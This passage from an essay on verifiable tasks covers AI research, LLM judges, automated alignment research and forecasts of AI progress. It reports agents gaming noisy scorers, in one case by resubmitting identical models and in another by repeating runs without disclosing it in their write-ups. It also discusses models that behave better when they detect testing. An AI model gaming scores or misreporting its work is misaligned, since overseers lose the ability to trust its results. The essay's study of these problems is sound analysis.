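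The judge thus has to turn its opinion into checks that somebody else can repeat. On 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, this system ranked a passing attempt first on 30. A judge that used the same language model but returned only scores did so on 24. This margin may overstate the improvement, because the older, score-only method's best published result, with a different language model, corresponds to about 28 of the 36. Sun and colleagues also gave credit if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, which favors a system with only five possible verdicts because it will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

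In two of the six misses, the system compared an attempt with files that the agent itself had changed, and so approved a wrong result. In two others, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only attempt that had passed. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

The same system can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working. With these checks, one agent passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63 and solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, with one run per task. But the work took about ten times as long, which is tolerable for a single important answer but much less so when training needs millions of scores.

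### Alignment research with a score attached

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is usually hard to verify. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave part of it a measurable outcome in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They took ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each, they chose three to five public benchmarks. The task was to find a training method that improves a small language model's scores on all of them.

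For each benchmark, the scorer works out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new training has closed:

$$\mathrm{closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}$$

The scorer then takes the geometric mean of the n results by multiplying them together and taking the nth root. Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 40% to 70%, a second from 80% to 90%, and a third from 60% to 62%. The shares of the gap to 100% that it closes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.35, but their geometric mean is only 0.23, and it would be zero if the third benchmark hadn't improved at all. A method therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on another. The scorer also rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

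Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, and saw one another's results. Each candidate solution is a training method, so scoring it includes about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. That is practical for the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, but 8,192,000 scores would take about 4 million GPU-hours, so this task suits a search much better than it suits training the agents themselves. On some benchmarks, a language model does the grading instead of a short program.

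The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For all ten, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better in almost every case when tested with Petri, a tool in which a language model plays out scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Using several benchmarks was important because the improvement didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one. The complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons on sycophancy.

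Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't regard the results as a direct comparison.

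The agents sometimes cheated in a way that any noisy scorer makes possible. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### What the score leaves out

The original question was how to make an AI system that behaves well, but the agents worked on how to raise certain benchmark scores without lowering others. People had already done much of the difficult part by deciding that these ten failures matter and that these benchmarks measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark. They also didn't test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, or how the models behave in real use.

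Bowkis and colleagues argue that this gap is unavoidable for very capable systems. The direct test would be to put the system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers have to measure something else and then judge how strong that evidence is, which they can't do with a benchmark. Combining many results is also hard, because ten reassuring tests provide much less evidence than they seem to if all ten would miss a model that recognises when it is being tested.

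Carlsmith's essay helps to show which research in the field can be made easier to verify in this way. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, people mainly ask whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and experiments and mathematics have given them a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and thinking about the distant future, experiments and proofs don't settle much, so people have to rely on thinking about the question. Their record of reaching agreement there is much weaker, and they disagree even about which existing alignment research is good.

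Chen and colleagues moved some alignment research into the number-go-up group, which Carlsmith expected would sometimes be possible. He is also fairly optimistic about the experimental part of the field. He has doubts about questions such as whether a safety argument for a new kind of system leaves out a way the system could fail. A model might write a fluent answer that misses the same things its readers miss, and they would rate it highly. In other research, such an error usually wastes time and somebody tries again, but there may be no second attempt if people released a dangerous system because of the argument.

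There are two main proposals for making this kind of work easier to verify, though neither provides a short scorer. One is to help people judge more than they could unaided, either by dividing the judging into smaller questions or by having models argue opposite sides in front of a person. Carlsmith doubts that this can extend human judgment without limit, since a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory no matter how finely the evaluation was divided. Bowkis and colleagues add that such methods don't yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

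The other proposal is to train a model on tasks that people can check and rely on it to do equally well on tasks that they can't. Carlsmith suggests testing this in stages. If people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Good results on level 2 are evidence that the model will also do well on level 3, provided that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2 and that the model isn't deliberately behaving better when it knows people can check its work.

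## What the label predicts about AI progress

People mostly use the label "easy to verify" to forecast AI progress, and the main uncertainty in these forecasts is how far skills carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Karpathy argues that hand-written programs automated work that people could specify, such as bookkeeping, and he expects trained neural networks to automate work that people can verify. Progress on other work depends on models imitating people or on their training happening to carry over. He therefore expects a "jagged" pattern, with models surpassing the best experts at maths and code but lagging at creative and strategic work.

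### What forecasters mean by "verifiable"

Forecasters use several definitions. The narrowest is Ryan Greenblatt's, from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post about software engineering (SWE). The table compares Greenblatt's, Wei's and Karpathy's definitions with the three conditions for an easy-to-verify task.

| Condition | Wei | Karpathy | Greenblatt |
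|---|---|---|---|
| A short program returns the right score | Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is. Low noise: the score tracks quality closely | Rewardable: an automated process can reward any attempt | Easy to verify: a good enough set of tests isn't hard to write |
| Scoring uses few resources | Fast: seconds per solution. Scalable: many solutions at once | Efficient: a model can make many attempts | Cheap to verify: running the tests isn't hard |
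| Scoring has no side effects | Not mentioned | Resettable: a new attempt can start | Not mentioned |
| Extra requirements | Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions by how good they are | None | The task is software. His main forecasts also assume that it needs few new ideas |

Wei counts a task as easy to verify even if a person, rather than a program, has to check the result. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which any layperson can quickly check. But laypeople can't check the millions of websites a training run would produce, and they wouldn't notice a security hole anyway. Wei's list also leaves out side effects, so it can't explain why models have improved slowly at using live shopping sites, where success is obvious but nobody can practise freely.

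Karpathy requires automation but doesn't require the reward to match what anyone wants. His examples of verifiable tasks include maximising the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure that time to the second, but the measurement is weak evidence of whether viewers are glad they watched.

Wei's "low noise" comes closest to the requirement that scores be right. He describes it as a tight correlation between the score and the quality of the solution. This description doesn't distinguish random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger.

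The continuous reward goes beyond the definition, which a task can meet with a pass/fail score. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests and none of a model's 16 attempts passes them all. A pass/fail scorer gives every attempt 0, so DeepSeek's formula gives the model nothing to learn from. If the scorer instead returns the number of tests passed, and 12 attempts pass three tests while 4 pass five, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The better attempts then get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. These are the same advantages as when 4 of 16 attempts were completely correct, because the formula only compares each attempt with its group.

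Making more attempts is a poor substitute for a graded score. If one attempt in a million succeeds, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts contains a success, and a run as long as DeepSeek's would include about five successes.

Wei points out that averaging pass/fail results over many examples produces a continuous reward. This works when one candidate solution is tested on many examples, such as a program that labels 1,000 photographs. It doesn't help with a single hard question if all 16 attempts fail, because the average is still zero.

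### Testing verifier's law

Wei calls his forecast verifier's law. He claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

His main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four of his properties would struggle to become popular. So we have few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with, and the benchmark results would look much the same if AI were improving at everything.

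The second part of the law is probably false if taken literally. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. A solution exists, and one line of code can check it, but much of the internet's encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers in practice. The task has no useful graded score, because a guess with one wrong digit gets you no closer to the factor.

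Wei also predicts, more carefully, that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within the next few years. Factoring isn't a counterexample to that, but the prediction depends on what "solved" means. For example, length is a fast, exact and graded score for a route through 100,000 towns, and good routes are easy to find, but nobody has a practical method that always finds the shortest one. The prediction is much more plausible if "solved" means matching the best known answer. Wei's own example is a problem of this sort, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. In the study described earlier, AlphaEvolve, which he cites as the best public illustration of his idea, usually but not always matched or beat the best known answer.

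The law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If no AI ever finds Conway's network of 99 points, that may be because no such network exists.

### Why large software projects went better than expected

Greenblatt's claim is easier to test because he gives numbers. He uses METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. He adds that the 50% mostly reflects differences between tasks, so a model may complete some tasks of that length almost every time and others almost never.

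He estimated that the horizon on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he now considers even 100 plausible. He put the horizon at between one month and several years as of 1 March 2026, if the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost. The horizon for 90% success was much shorter. Partly because of these results, he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

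These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on tasks he hasn't disclosed. Greenblatt had AI agents work on two software projects that he thinks would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. On each, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. That is impressive, but it is at most a third of his lowest estimate for a whole project, and time horizons are supposed to count only finished tasks. The code quality was low. Greenblatt also spent one or two hours writing guidance and sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going.

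Greenblatt gives two explanations for the large gap. Developers can use a score that is easy to compute to train the model, and the model can use one to check itself while it works. An agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for days, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

A simple calculation shows how much the second effect could matter. Suppose each step of a project has a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the project. The chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after about 69 steps. If tests catch 95% of the mistakes in time to fix them, the risk per step falls to 0.05%, and the chance of finishing doesn't fall to 50% until about 1,386 steps, 20 times as many. I chose 95% to produce that factor; nobody has measured it. Catching 97.5% of mistakes instead of 95% doubles the length again, and the next doubling takes another 1.25 percentage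 points. Greenblatt expects something similar for real projects, with each doubling of the horizon easier than the last.

He ranks tasks in three levels:

1. Software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, including by the AI itself.
2. Tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the AI can't easily check while it works.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

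He thinks the performance gap between levels 1 and 2 is much larger than the gap between levels 2 and 3. If so, who can run the scorer is important for forecasting, but the definition of an easy-to-verify task leaves this out. For example, a contest problem meets the definition even if the answer key is hidden from the solver.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested what happens when a solver loses access to the score. Their eight tasks are small AI research problems, such as choosing training data, with graded scores that usually take less than ten minutes to compute. The model being tested designs the experiments, and a separate coding model carries them out. The researchers divide the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed, so a ratio of 2 means the model needed half as much.

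On four of the tasks, they also withheld the scoring method, the scores and the data used to calculate them. The ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own tests in place of the missing scorer, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. These results fit Greenblatt's account, though the effect is far smaller than a factor of 20. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since one concerns computing time and the other the length of a task.

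### MirrorCode

Greenblatt also relied on then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI about having AI rebuild existing software. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results of this kind for METR in *MirrorCode* on 10 April, and Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in June.

A model has to recreate a command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and score its own work on a set of visible tests. To pass, its program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs. These are level 1 tasks in Greenblatt's ranking, and most of them are public.

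Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they failed. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. That is 7 to 60 times the 11.3 hours that METR's usual rule gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a rough comparison between different models, and one success doesn't establish a time horizon, but Greenblatt's factor of 20 falls within the range.

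According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs.

The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. The models rebuilt some programs that had passed a check for memorisation and failed on others that showed signs of it, so memorisation probably isn't the main explanation, though Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped. In a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR says that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than it had hoped, and that models had partly saturated the benchmark before it was finished. Both points are consistent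 with Greenblatt's view that models do unusually well on this kind of task.

### Easy to check or easy to divide?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that these tasks suit AI largely because people can split them up. An unlimited supply of programmers could rebuild an existing program even if each worked on it for only a few days and then left. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, fix the problem, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The project might take one person a year, but nobody would have to understand all of it. The horizon would be a few days or a week if measured by how long each person has to stay.

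The commenter expected such a team to write hard-to-maintain code and make many mistakes where there are no tests. Greenblatt's agents had similar faults. Searching for security holes is also easy to divide among people, because they can look in different places.

Greenblatt largely agreed. He thought a few days was a reasonable guess on this alternative measure, and said his own system works mostly by dividing tasks up. But he added that AI could still have a large effect if companies can divide up important work in the same way. He was also assuming a budget of at most about what a human would cost, and a team that keeps replacing its members might need far more labour than that budget would cover.

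The two explanations predict different results. If training on the score explains the progress, models should soon do equally well on any easy-to-score task that developers train on. If being able to divide the work into parts explains it, models should still struggle with a formal proof that depends on one difficult idea, even though a proof checker can score it in seconds. Results on MirrorCode can't show which explanation is right, because its tasks are both easy to check and easy to divide. The explanations also overlap, since a newcomer can work safely on part of a program only because the tests show whether a change has broken something.

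One of Greenblatt's own experiments somewhat supports the view that easy scoring isn't enough. He asked agents to improve a piece of AI research that people had already heavily optimised. Verifying the results was easy and took few resources, but the agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They kept making small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing between them.

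### Research without a quick verdict

In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of May 2026, Patel argues that the evidence for a major scientific theory can take centuries to arrive. This challenges some people's expectation that AI will make scientific breakthroughs soon because science is verifiable. Ancient critics rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because nearby stars would then seem to shift during the year, which they did not observe. The stars do seem to shift, but nobody measured it until 1838.

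Early scores can also favour the wrong theory. When Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, it was no simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and predicted the planets' positions less accurately, so a scorer that rewarded accuracy would have rejected it.

The same kind of reasoning can succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was responsible, and they found Neptune almost exactly where the calculations had put it. Mercury strayed too, so they looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. It is fairly easy to check whether a planet is there, but nobody could easily check when to give up on Vulcan and look for a new theory.

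Patel's examples show that developers can't train directly on the final verdict about a big theory, but that doesn't mean AI can't reach one. Human scientists didn't have the verdict either, and as Patel says, they made progress through judgement that nobody can fully put into words. A model might pick up some of that judgement from their writing. Most scientific work also doesn't involve choosing between grand theories, and much of it produces results within weeks.

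*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for improving a language model. The test compared the agent's method with one from a recent paper that the agent hadn't seen. Fable 5's method made no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for slower training and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task.

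Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless method look better, and neither properly explained this in its write-up. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper did better but still fell short of its result. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

This task has a scoring rule, since a program can score the trained model, but each score is noisy and needs an expensive training run. The task also requires a new method, so we can't tell from this result whether cost, noise or the need for new ideas contributed most to the failure. The result also comes from only one paper.

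Another experiment came closer to having no scoring rule. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and six days to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they were bad at deciding which hypothesis deserved more work and when to abandon one. The two rejections are limited evidence because the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

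On the TasteVal tasks, where a score was always available, models did much better at research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best expert with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 model solutions they classified, or in any of the human ones. These tasks therefore reward skilful use of known methods and can't show what happens when known methods aren't enough.

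### Progress that a pass/fail verdict hides

Models may still be improving at hard-to-verify tasks even when their results are poor. In the reproduction experiment mentioned at the start, 12 models released over three years each tried three times to recreate a study from 2018. In that study, two programs argue about which digit an image shows by revealing one pixel at a time, and a judge sees only six pixels before it decides. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

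The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the study, so judging only pass or fail would make the ability seem to have appeared suddenly. Some of the later failures were small. In one, a missing minus sign made the two programs cooperate when they should have been opponents.

Suppose that a model meets each of the 14 requirements with probability r, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is r¹⁴:

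| Chance of meeting one requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

Going from 70% to 80% hardly changes the number of complete successes, but going from 90% to 99% nearly quadruples it. If someone asks each new model for a research idea and finds every answer unusable, the models may still be improving within the range at the top of this table.

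This was one task, with one person's list of requirements, and the original study had been public for years. Reproducing a known experiment is also easier to judge than choosing a new one. The result is still a good reason to use graded measurements before concluding that models aren't getting better at something. It doesn't show that research judgement is improving at the same rate. Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving considerably more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks, particularly where developers can't easily train on a score.

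### Which prediction the evidence supports

Several things differ between the successes and the failures, so we can't put the whole difference down to verification.

| Work | Is a score cheap? | Can the solver see it while working? | Are known methods enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding gotree | Yes | Yes, on the visible tests | Yes | Nearly perfect in 14 hours |
| Small AI research problems | Fairly | Yes | Apparently | Best model ahead of the best expert |
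| Four of the same problems with the scorer withheld | Fairly | No | Apparently | Ratio roughly halved |
| Improving heavily optimised AI research | Yes | Yes | Probably not | About a week of human progress |
| Inventing a training method | No | Yes, at a high cost | No | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Answering an open research question | There is no agreed score | No | Unclear | Both papers rejected |

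The evidence best supports a narrower prediction than verifier's law. AI will manage unusually large projects soonest where known methods are enough and the model can check its own progress with little effort as it goes. A graded score should speed this up, because a model can then learn from failed attempts. The definition of an easy-to-verify task covers easy checking but not the other requirements, so the label alone is a useful hint but isn't enough to forecast progress.

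The evidence suggests that AI also improves on tasks without a scorer, but more slowly and in ways that are harder to see. Even where the prediction holds, it applies only to scores. The project maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

Greenblatt thinks the narrower prediction also covers little of today's AI research, because little of that research is both cheap to verify and doable without new ideas. Building internal tools often qualifies, but many experiments are expensive to run, and others take judgement to design or interpret. He therefore expects that if AI became very good at only the easily checked parts, companies would get a moderate speed-up before some other part of the work held them back.
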